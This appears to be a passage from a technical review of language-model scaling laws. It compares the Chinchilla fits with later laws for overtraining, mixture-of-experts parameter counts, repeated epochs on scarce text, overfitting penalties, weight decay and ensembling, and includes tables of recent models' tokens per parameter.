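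| Coefficients | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Serving operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 billion | 0.62 trillion | 48 | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² | 10.0 × 10²² |
| Original | 7 billion | 1.33 trillion | 190 | 5.6 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Corrected | 13 billion | 0.26 trillion | 20 | 2.0 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²² |
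| Corrected | 7 billion | 0.58 trillion | 82 | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |

The corrected coefficients strengthen the argument for the smaller model. They lower the estimate for training, so serving makes up a larger share of the total, and the smaller model saves 28%. Its savings in serving offset its extra training after about 330 billion served tokens.

The better the model, the more demand it takes to justify the same shift to a smaller model trained on more text. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model at a demand of 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend 6 billion parameters and 18% more text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model at a demand of 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, which saves 28%. When demand is well below the number of training tokens, the training-only optimum is close to the best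 choice.

Llama 3 8B, with about 1,900 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case. Under the corrected law, a model of 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training computation. But it would cost more than four times as much to run, so Meta's choice breaks even after roughly 11 trillion served tokens. A ratio of 1,900 would be the best choice only if demand were about 190 trillion tokens, or 260 billion a day for two years. Meta lets anyone download and run the model, so much of the saving goes to other people.

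### Whether extra text keeps helping

The calculation relies on a law that DeepMind fitted mostly to runs with far lower ratios. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and never repeated any text. At every size, loss was still falling at the highest ratio, as was the error on tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems. However, only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The others stopped at or below 1,000, about half the ratio of Llama 3 8B.

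When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of more text at higher ratios. The fitted ideal loss, E, rose from 0.17 to 1.45 nats as they included longer runs, which suggests that the shorter runs had barely constrained it. No version of the law fitted the longest runs of the smallest model well. The break-even point for Llama 3 8B is therefore probably higher than 11 trillion tokens.

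They also found no evidence for De Vries's 2023 proposal that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the larger model's loss. But a loss curve that is still falling doesn't show that the smaller model will eventually catch up. In the Chinchilla law, adding tokens keeps shrinking the data term but leaves the size term unchanged. With equal exponents of 0.35, a model with less than about a seventh of the optimal parameters would never catch up, even though every extra token would improve it a little. The law therefore implies a minimum size, though a lower one than De Vries proposed.

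Developers also need to predict the loss of a long run before paying for it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of computation C and the ratio M = D/N. With equal exponents it becomes

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) / C^η

where η is half the old exponent, and a and b are constants. For a fixed ratio, the loss above E falls as a power of computation, and changing the ratio multiplies it by a constant factor. On a log-log plot, the curves for different ratios are parallel lines, which is what Gadre and colleagues found for ratios from 20 to 640. If the best ratio is 20 and η is 0.18, training at 640 makes the loss above E about 20% higher than the best split would, whatever the budget.

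They fitted this formula to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. The formula accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much computation as the five runs together. They needed the run at 320 because runs at a single ratio can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. This also reconciles their result with that of Sardana and colleagues, whose fits went wrong without the long runs.

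Loss on web text is only a stand-in for what users want. Gadre and colleagues found that they could use the loss to predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tests to within one percentage point, though errors on individual tests were harder to predict.

### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Both of those studies tested models straight after pretraining, but developers nearly always fine-tune a model before releasing it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning.

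One study used versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. It fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, with a separately chosen learning rate. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better results. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard set of science questions. Overall it did no better than a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning cancelled the benefit of the last half of pretraining. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter.

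This comparison is confounded because the saved states came from a single run whose learning rate was falling throughout. Springer and colleagues removed the confound by pretraining models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. With more pretraining, the loss after adding noise fell at first, because the gain from pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, and then rose. The loss after fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also fell and then rose. Smaller changes to the parameters delayed the rise, but they also limited how much the model could learn from fine-tuning.

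There is good evidence that long pretraining makes small models more fragile, but much weaker evidence on whether this should change how developers train. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in OLMo-2-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. The threshold may depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters, or larger models may be less susceptible, but their experiments can't show which. They also left reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, to future work.

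Developers have gone well past 2,500 tokens per parameter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models for agentic tasks, describes one with 3.7 billion parameters pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,900 per parameter. Its developers began training it on examples of agents at work when they lengthened its context, before post-training. That might reduce how much the parameters have to change later, but nobody has compared this model with a version pretrained for less time.

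### Active and total parameters

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them, so its developer can add experts without adding operations per token. As *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a dense model becomes more expensive to train as it grows, so the cost of serving a mixture-of-experts model has to be considered separately.

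The same paper gives a formula for the number of active parameters. Take a dense model of N parameters in which a share a belongs to the layers that the experts replace. If each token goes to K experts, the active count is about

(Ka + 1 − a) × N

Suppose N is 10 billion, a is two thirds and K is 2. Then about 17 billion parameters are active, whether there are 8 experts or 64. Replacing K with the number of experts gives the total, which is 57 billion parameters with 8 experts and 430 billion with 64. If both models train on 10 trillion tokens, both have 600 tokens per active parameter, but the model with 8 experts has 176 tokens per total parameter and the model with 64 has 23.

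A mixture model's computation depends on its active parameters, so *GLaM* (2021), on an early family of these models, paired its sparse models with dense ones of similar active size. For DeepSeek-V3, putting the 37 billion active parameters into 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists, while using all 671 billion parameters would give 18 times as much.

Storage capacity depends on the total number of parameters, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters, which could hold about 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. At 2.9 bits per token, its 15.5 trillion training tokens contain about 45 trillion bits. So Kimi K2 could have stored no more than about 8% of its training text, even though it was trained on only 15.5 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters.

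The total parameter count also determines how much memory the model needs. The successor, Kimi K3, uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot's announcement of the model (Kimi, 2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators. The operation count of 2N therefore understates the cost of serving a very large mixture.

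It is less clear whether total or active parameters better predict quality. Two K2-Horizon models come close to a direct test because both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is dense, with 32 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 36 billion, of which about 4 billion are active. The mixture matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, so the total predicted quality much better than the active count did. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that performs on par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters against Pro's 49 billion, and credits better training data for part of the gain. Neither count is enough to predict quality when the data and the training method also change.

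### Ratios of recent models

Developers of open-weight models often publish both the parameter count and the number of pretraining tokens. The figures in the table come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*, and from Epoch AI's entry for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
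|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 40 | 667 |
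| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 12 | 248 |
| K2-Horizon mixture (2026) | 36 billion | about 4 billion | 22 trillion | 611 | about 5,500 |
| K2-Horizon dense (2026) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 688 | 688 |

The largest mixtures have between 12 and 22 tokens per total parameter, which is probably close to the rule of twenty only by coincidence. DeepMind fitted the rule to dense models, in which total and active parameter counts are the same, and its derivation doesn't specify which count to use for a mixture. Researchers fit new laws for mixtures. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), for example, counts only activated computation towards the training budget, though it also reports total parameters.

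A ratio of hundreds of tokens per active parameter does not prove that a developer was trying to make the model cheaper to serve. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean mixture-of-experts model, used scaling laws to choose its size under a fixed computing budget, and arrived at 248 tokens per active parameter. If those laws are right, a ratio that would be heavy overtraining for a dense model can be close to compute-optimal for a mixture-of-experts model.

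Convenience is another reason for high ratios. Once a company has prepared a large corpus, it tends to train every size of model on all of it. DeepSeek's two V4 models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so the smaller has nearly four times as many tokens per active parameter. Llama 2 follows the same pattern in Epoch AI's list. Its 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives ratios of 29 and 286. Ratios have also risen because corpora have grown. Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a ratio of 214. Some of the newer text is artificial, including about 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models.

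Serving cost is still a plausible motive, and the pressure to reduce it is increasing. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A model that is cheap to run also saves its developer money before any customer uses it, because developers now generate large amounts of model output for post-training.

For some recent models, the ratio is hard to establish. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train K2 on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens. Adding these to K2's original training tokens gives about 30 tokens per total parameter and 950 per active one, but an image token may not be equivalent to a text token. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters but no token count. If Moonshot trained K3 on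 as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, K3 would have about 12 tokens per total parameter and 317 per active one. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that Moonshot retuned the ratio for K3's new architecture, so applying K2's ratio to K3 would be a guess.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts or training-token totals of their leading models. In the 2022 to 2025 part of Epoch AI's list, every model after Chinchilla has open weights, though some of the licences restrict use. Even for open models, the figures can be guesses. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-1 was trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter but marks the estimate as speculative, while the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a table of open-weight flagships, lists the token count as undisclosed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute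 concerned with AI risk, states that models are consistently overtrained and smaller than the compute-optimal size because laboratories want cheap inference. Data from open models support this if only active parameters are counted. For the leading closed models, the claim is inferred from prices and incentives.

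## What happens when a large model rereads a small corpus

The developers in the last table all had trillions of training tokens. A developer working in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may have only about 100 million after filtering, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). In this data-limited setting, U is fixed but computation is plentiful, so the developer can use the computation for more epochs or more parameters.

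Suppose a model with N parameters trains on U unique tokens for R extra epochs after the first. It sees D = U(1 + R) tokens, and training takes about 6NU(1 + R) operations. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number of parameters times the number of epochs is about 6.7 billion. This is enough for roughly ten epochs of a 700-million-parameter model or three epochs of a 2.2-billion-parameter one. The Chinchilla law is poorly suited to choosing between them because it counts every repeated token as new.

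### Four epochs are nearly as good as new text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on samples of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, they kept the model size and the total number of training tokens constant and varied how much of the text was distinct. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. In a similar comparison at 4.2 billion parameters, average scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, then dropped.

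To turn this into a formula, they assumed that each rereading is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up the shrinking values gives the *effective data*, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The fitted constant R* is 15.4, so each rereading is worth about 6% less than the last. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much text. The multiple is 10.6 for 16 epochs and 15.2 for 40, and it never exceeds 16.4, however long the developer trains.

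"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" puts a similar ceiling on effective model size. Once a model is larger than the compute-optimal size for its unique text, each additional parameter counts for less than the one before, with a decay constant of 5.3 instead of the 15.4 used for repeated tokens. The effective size can therefore never exceed 6.3 times the compute-optimal size, or about one parameter for every three unique tokens.

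Under these constants, the benefit of extra parameters shrinks faster than that of extra epochs, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised using most additional computation for more epochs. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law suggests, trained for more epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, against 2.376 for the model sized by that law. They also applied their own law to Galactica, Meta's 2022 science model, which had 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. They estimated that 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs would have been a better use of the same computation.

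### Runs that get worse

In the experiments, extra epochs could increase loss. The formula doesn't allow for this, because effective data never shrinks as R grows. With 100 million unique tokens, loss was lowest at 20 to 60 times the parameters and epochs of the compute-optimal single-epoch model, and rose beyond that. Even after a single pass over 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters had clearly higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

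Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their formula to 182 runs. They left out the runs they could identify as overfitted and most of those that showed double descent, in which loss rose at around 200 epochs and later fell again. In the journal version, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) defend this choice by arguing that predicting how far loss would climb has little practical value, because a developer can always stop training or use a smaller model. They also tried a formula that allows loss to rise, fitting it to 296 runs, including those they had left out, but it greatly overestimated the value of repeated text.

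Their defence works for a developer who is watching a run and can stop it, but it works less well for planning. The developer has to choose the model's size before training, and how many epochs it takes for loss to start rising depends on that size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for up to 16 epochs and found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, a result no effective-data formula can fit.

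### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues modelled the harm directly. They trained nine sizes of model, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs and without early stopping. After fitting the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, they measured the extra loss of the repeated runs, which grows with the number of epochs and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. The simplest formula that captures this adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

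L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

A repeated token still lowers the data term as much as a new one would, but every extra epoch also adds to the penalty. The penalty is proportional to N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, so halving the unique tokens per parameter doubles it. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fitted value of P is 0.023.

The table uses their constants to compare an 8.7-billion-parameter model that has five unique tokens per parameter with a 500-million-parameter model that has 0.2. Its figures are in nats.

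| Epochs | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion tokens: data term | Penalty | Sum | 500 million parameters, 100 million tokens: data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 2.31 |

At four epochs, the penalty is 25 times as large for the small corpus as for the large one. The 500-million-parameter model reaches its lowest loss at about four epochs, and by 16 epochs its loss is higher than after one.

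The larger model is far outside the range of the experiments, but the formula's prediction is reasonable. Muennighoff and colleagues found that its loss after four epochs was 0.5%, or about 0.01 nats, higher than with all-new text, and the formula gives 0.014. By the formula's figure, repetition lost more than a fifth of the possible gain, because three extra epochs of new text would have lowered the loss by only 0.063.

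Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the best number of epochs, k:

k^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)

With U fixed, k falls roughly as N^−0.7, so larger models should reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong tested this with a different optimiser and no weight decay, training models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after 15.3 epochs at 127 million parameters and after 3.6 epochs at 2 billion. The formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicts about 26 and 3.7 epochs, which is very close for the larger model but too high for the smaller one, probably because the formula treats every extra epoch as equally harmful. In a version with four fitted constants, each extra epoch is more harmful than the last.

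Among the paper's own runs that repeated data, the one-constant penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss and the four-constant version 99%, compared with 58% for effective data. But these runs covered only models of 25 to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens, because the largest models and corpora in the grid were trained for only one epoch.

The size of P depends heavily on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues and got a P of 0.0029, an eighth of the value for their own runs. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, to 0.0071. Switching to a more heavily filtered corpus of educational web pages changed P by only 5%.

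These values help explain why the largest Stanford model needed such heavy weight decay. It had seven parameters per unique token and trained for eight epochs, so its penalty would be 1.1 nats at P = 0.023 and 0.35 nats at P = 0.0071.

### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some researchers have reported that repeated text harms larger models more than smaller ones, others that it harms them less, and others that model size makes little difference. Chai and Xiong reconcile these results by looking at what each experiment held constant.

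The extra loss from repetition is the difference in loss between a repeated run and a run of the same model on the same number of new tokens. Across 140 repeated runs with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, this extra loss was nearly proportional to R × N/U, a quantity that Lovelace and colleagues also use. The exponent was 1.07, and model size had almost no further effect.

If every model reads the same corpus, the number of parameters per unique token (N/U) grows with the model, so larger models overfit sooner. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same. Chai and Xiong trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. In another experiment, they trained every model on the same total number of tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and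 drew half of those tokens from a subset repeated eight times. Repetition harmed the largest model's performance about a third less than the smallest's on web text, and about a fifth less on code. One reason is that the embedding table, which they count in N here, makes up a smaller share of a large model.

A developer can reuse a small model's epoch count for a large one only by scaling up the unique text too. It is uncertain whether that works at much larger sizes. In the four-constant version of the penalty, with the usual weight decay, a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text incurs about three times the penalty, but Chai and Xiong found almost no such effect.

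They also calculated how much new text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens seen per parameter, repeats included. That is four to five epochs for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models with 300. The "four epochs" of Muennighoff and colleagues is therefore a fair rule near the compute-optimal ratio, but heavily trained small models tolerate more.

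The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.3 nats per token at four bytes per token. Shuffling the portions between epochs made almost no difference. Rereading hurt performance more on code than on prose. In a test with 59 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the loss on code after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the loss on books had not risen.

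### More epochs or more parameters

Lovelace and colleagues tested their law by using it to choose models they had not yet trained. For a given corpus and amount of computation, they used each of three laws to predict the best model size and epoch count, then trained the chosen models with the usual weight decay. The effective-data law comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, and the penalty law is the four-constant version. The table lists each choice and its loss in nats, converted from perplexity.

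| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million × 12 epochs: 3.23 | 500 million × 7: 3.17 | 700 million × 5: 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million × 8: 2.94 | 550 million × 6: 2.93 | 700 million × 5: 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million × 10: 3.02 | 950 million × 7: 2.96 | 2.2 billion × 3: 2.88 |

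The penalty law gave the lowest loss every time, and the lowest average error on 19 downstream tasks. The margin was tiny in the middle row and substantial in the last. Doubling the computation on 500 million tokens made the models chosen by the other two laws worse, probably because those laws increased both the model size and the number of epochs, which both increase overfitting. The penalty law cut the epochs from five to three. Its 2.2-billion-parameter model performed better than all the previous models, although it was twice the size of any model used to fit the law and had less than a quarter of a unique training token per parameter.

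This reverses the advice to favour epochs, mostly because of how Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla part of their law. They took its constants from DeepMind's published results on C4 instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in loss across their single-epoch runs, where nothing repeats and the Chinchilla law ought to work well. Refitting to the same runs raises this to 99%. With the refitted baseline, the constant that limits the value of extra parameters rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the ceiling on parameters. That ceiling had mostly been compensating for the poor baseline. Without it, even the effective-data law favours larger models and fewer epochs.

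In the direct test, the model with 27% fewer parameters did better. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to those runs, the penalty formula also puts the smaller model ahead, but by only 0.005 nats, while the measured gap was 0.017. Both model sizes were close to the best choice for five to ten epochs on 25 billion tokens with a recipe that overfitted little.

At moderate amounts of computation, model size and the number of epochs should probably grow together. In Chai and Xiong's fitted law, both grow roughly as the square root of computation, with about 16 to 24 tokens seen per parameter, counting repeats. For 500 million unique tokens, the law's lowest loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about three unique tokens per parameter. Beyond that point, extra computation raises the loss for any model in their range, which excludes models with fewer than five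 tokens seen per parameter. They also found that the loss changes very little near the best choice, so training for an epoch or two more or less raises it only slightly.

To gain from still more computation, a developer has to train much larger models for only a few epochs, as in the last row of the table. With the usual weight decay, even this soon stops lowering the loss. Lovelace and colleagues used 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train a 5-billion-parameter model for two epochs on the same 500 million tokens. Its loss was 2.90, slightly worse than the 2.88 of the 2.2-billion-parameter model. With weight decay of 1.0, they trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model for four epochs with the same number of operations and got 2.81.

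Heavier weight decay makes a model worse on text it reads only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicts that heavier decay helps above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and this threshold rises with the amount of text. Both the best model size and the best weight decay therefore depend on how scarce text is relative to computation.

### The SoftQ law

The penalty applies when a developer uses one recipe for every run. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked how low the loss can go when the developer tunes the recipe for each combination of N and U. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, and searched for the best epoch count, weight decay and learning rate for each combination.

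In this setting, the Chinchilla law has a flaw that no choice of constants can repair. If the size term and the data term simply add up, then the loss from having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million is

B/(100 million)^β − B/(400 million)^β

which is the same for every model because N does not appear in it. But a very small model can't make use of even 100 million tokens, so extra text should hardly help it, whereas a large model has the capacity to learn from all of it. The measured losses follow this pattern. In the law that Xu and colleagues fitted to them, the gap between the two corpora is 0.26 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.44 at 1.4 billion.

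Their alternative, SoftQ, adds the two terms first and then raises the sum to a power:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When one term in the brackets is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one barely changes the sum, so a model short of text gains little from more parameters, and vice versa. The constant ρ sets how sharply the law switches between being limited by text and being limited by parameters. The law's form comes from a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common, and either its size or the amount of training text limits how many it learns.

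SoftQ has five constants, as many as the Chinchilla law, and fits much better. The table gives the typical error in nats on the 20 tuned models, on the five 400-million-token models (for which Xu and colleagues fitted the laws only to the smaller corpora), and on the tuned models of Kim and colleagues.

| Law | All 20 models | Predicting 400 million tokens | Models of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
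| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Effective data | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The prediction for the largest corpus is the most convincing result, because none of the laws were fitted to models trained on that corpus. But it extrapolates only from 300 to 400 million tokens.

The fitted law also predicts that when text is this scarce, adding parameters still helps, but much less than adding text. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, or 14 parameters per token, increasing the model's size without limit would lower its loss by about 0.03 nats, while doubling its text would lower it by 0.23.

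SoftQ leaves out the number of epochs, so a developer can't use it to decide how long to train. In the tuned settings for 100 million tokens, the best epoch count was 32 for the two smallest models and 16 for the three larger ones, which also used heavier weight decay. With such strong regularisation, even a model with 14 parameters per token did not overfit as early as the penalty law predicts for a weight decay of 0.1.

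SoftQ is probably unreliable for much larger corpora. Its fitted value for E, the loss of an ideal predictor, is 0.31 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 74% for the correct next token. Fitted to the runs of Kim and colleagues, the same formula gives an E of 2.44 nats, or a probability of about 9%. Such different values can both fit well because every model in these experiments is still far from having enough text, so the losses contain little information about where the curve would level off.

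## Training methods that let extra parameters help

Chai and Xiong found that beyond a certain point extra computation only raises the loss on a small corpus, but they trained without weight decay. Several other researchers report that better training methods reduce the number of tokens needed per parameter. This can mean that a model of a given size reaches the same loss with less text, or that a given amount of text supports a larger and better model than before.

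In the Chinchilla law with equal exponents, the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a fixed amount of computation is (B/A)^(1/α). If α is 0.3, a method that halves B alone cuts this ratio from 20 to about 2, because 0.5^(1/0.3) is roughly a tenth. A method that halves both A and B leaves it at 20.

Both methods would still let the original model reach its old loss with less text. At the best ratio the size term and the data term are equal, so suppose each is 1. Halving both lowers the loss above E from 2 to 1. The developer can then remove text until the data term triples from 0.5 to 1.5, which brings the total back to 2. Tripling the data term means using about 1/39 of the text.

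| What the method does | Best ratio for fixed computation | Ratio at which the same model regains its old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Halves B | 2 | 2 |
| Halves A and B | 20 | 0.5 |
| Halves A | 200 | 5 |

Any improvement in training lowers the figure in the last column, even if it makes a smaller model trained on more text the better use of a fixed budget. Matching the old loss with less text is therefore weak evidence that developers should build larger models. They should build larger ones only if the method shrinks the data term by more than the size term.

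Researchers usually report a method's data efficiency, which is how many times more unique text a baseline method would need to match its result. In the Chinchilla law, a method with a data efficiency of ten halves B and lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of ten. This holds only if the method adds no operations. Most of the methods below add a great many, because they train for more epochs or train several models, so they suit a developer who has spare computation but no more text.

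### Heavier weight decay

Kim and colleagues began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size on their 200 million tokens. Increasing the model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model. The lowest loss they reached with this setup was about 3.75.

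They then also tuned weight decay, using a search that adjusts the settings in turn. The best weight decay rose to 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the best number of epochs doubled at every size. The last two columns of the table show how much each step shrinks the weights at the starting learning rate.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs, usual decay | Epochs, tuned decay | Tuned weight decay | Shrinkage, usual decay | Shrinkage, tuned decay |
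|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 8 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 8 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.01% | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.003% | 0.32% |

The weight decay doubles with model size over the first three rows, as the formula for ridge regression would suggest. But the learning rate also changes, and the resulting shrinkage doesn't follow that trend. The difference between the two recipes is much clearer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a parameter that no longer received a gradient from the data would halve in about 220 steps under the tuned recipe and about 23,000 under the usual one.

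With the tuned settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. With N in billions of parameters, the losses follow

L = 3.431 + 0.05/N^1.02

This curve falls by about 0.3 nats between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Its exponent is close to 1, compared with about a third in the Chinchilla law, so doubling the model roughly halves the loss that more parameters could still remove. Little of that loss remains at 1.4 billion parameters, where the model is within 0.04 nats of 3.43, the curve's limit for an infinitely large model. By the same group's curves for corpus size, doubling the text would lower that limit by about 0.23 nats.

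To calculate data efficiency, Kim and colleagues measured the best loss of the ordinary recipe on four corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law to the results. According to this fit, the ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times the 200 million tokens to match the tuned recipe's loss of 3.43. Their ideal loss of about 1.9 and exponent of about 0.235 give roughly the same figure. The loss above the ideal is 1.85 nats for the ordinary recipe and 1.53 for the tuned one, and the ratio of these, 1.21, raised to the power 1/0.235 is about 2.2.

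The figure of 3.43 is an extrapolation to an infinitely large model, based on fitting three constants to four model sizes. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a measured data efficiency of 2.09, so little of the gain depends on the extrapolation. Retraining with different random seeds moved the estimated limits by at most 0.02.

These results support both meanings of the claim when text is scarce. With the heavier decay, a 300-million-parameter model reached 3.57, better than the ordinary recipe at any size, and larger models did better still. The results are not evidence against twenty tokens per parameter when text is plentiful, because the decay mostly reduces the overfitting penalty, which is zero in a single pass.

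### Averaging several models

An ensemble adds parameters without making any one model larger. Kim and colleagues trained M models of the same design, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. For each prediction, they averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

When each ensemble member had 300 million parameters, the loss approached a limit of 3.34 as members were added, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly as 1/M, where M is the number of members. A single member scored 3.57, so adding members could lower the loss by at most 0.23 nats. Three members achieve two thirds of that gain, for a loss of about 3.42. With 900 million parameters in total, they do slightly better than the fitted curve gives for a single model of any size.

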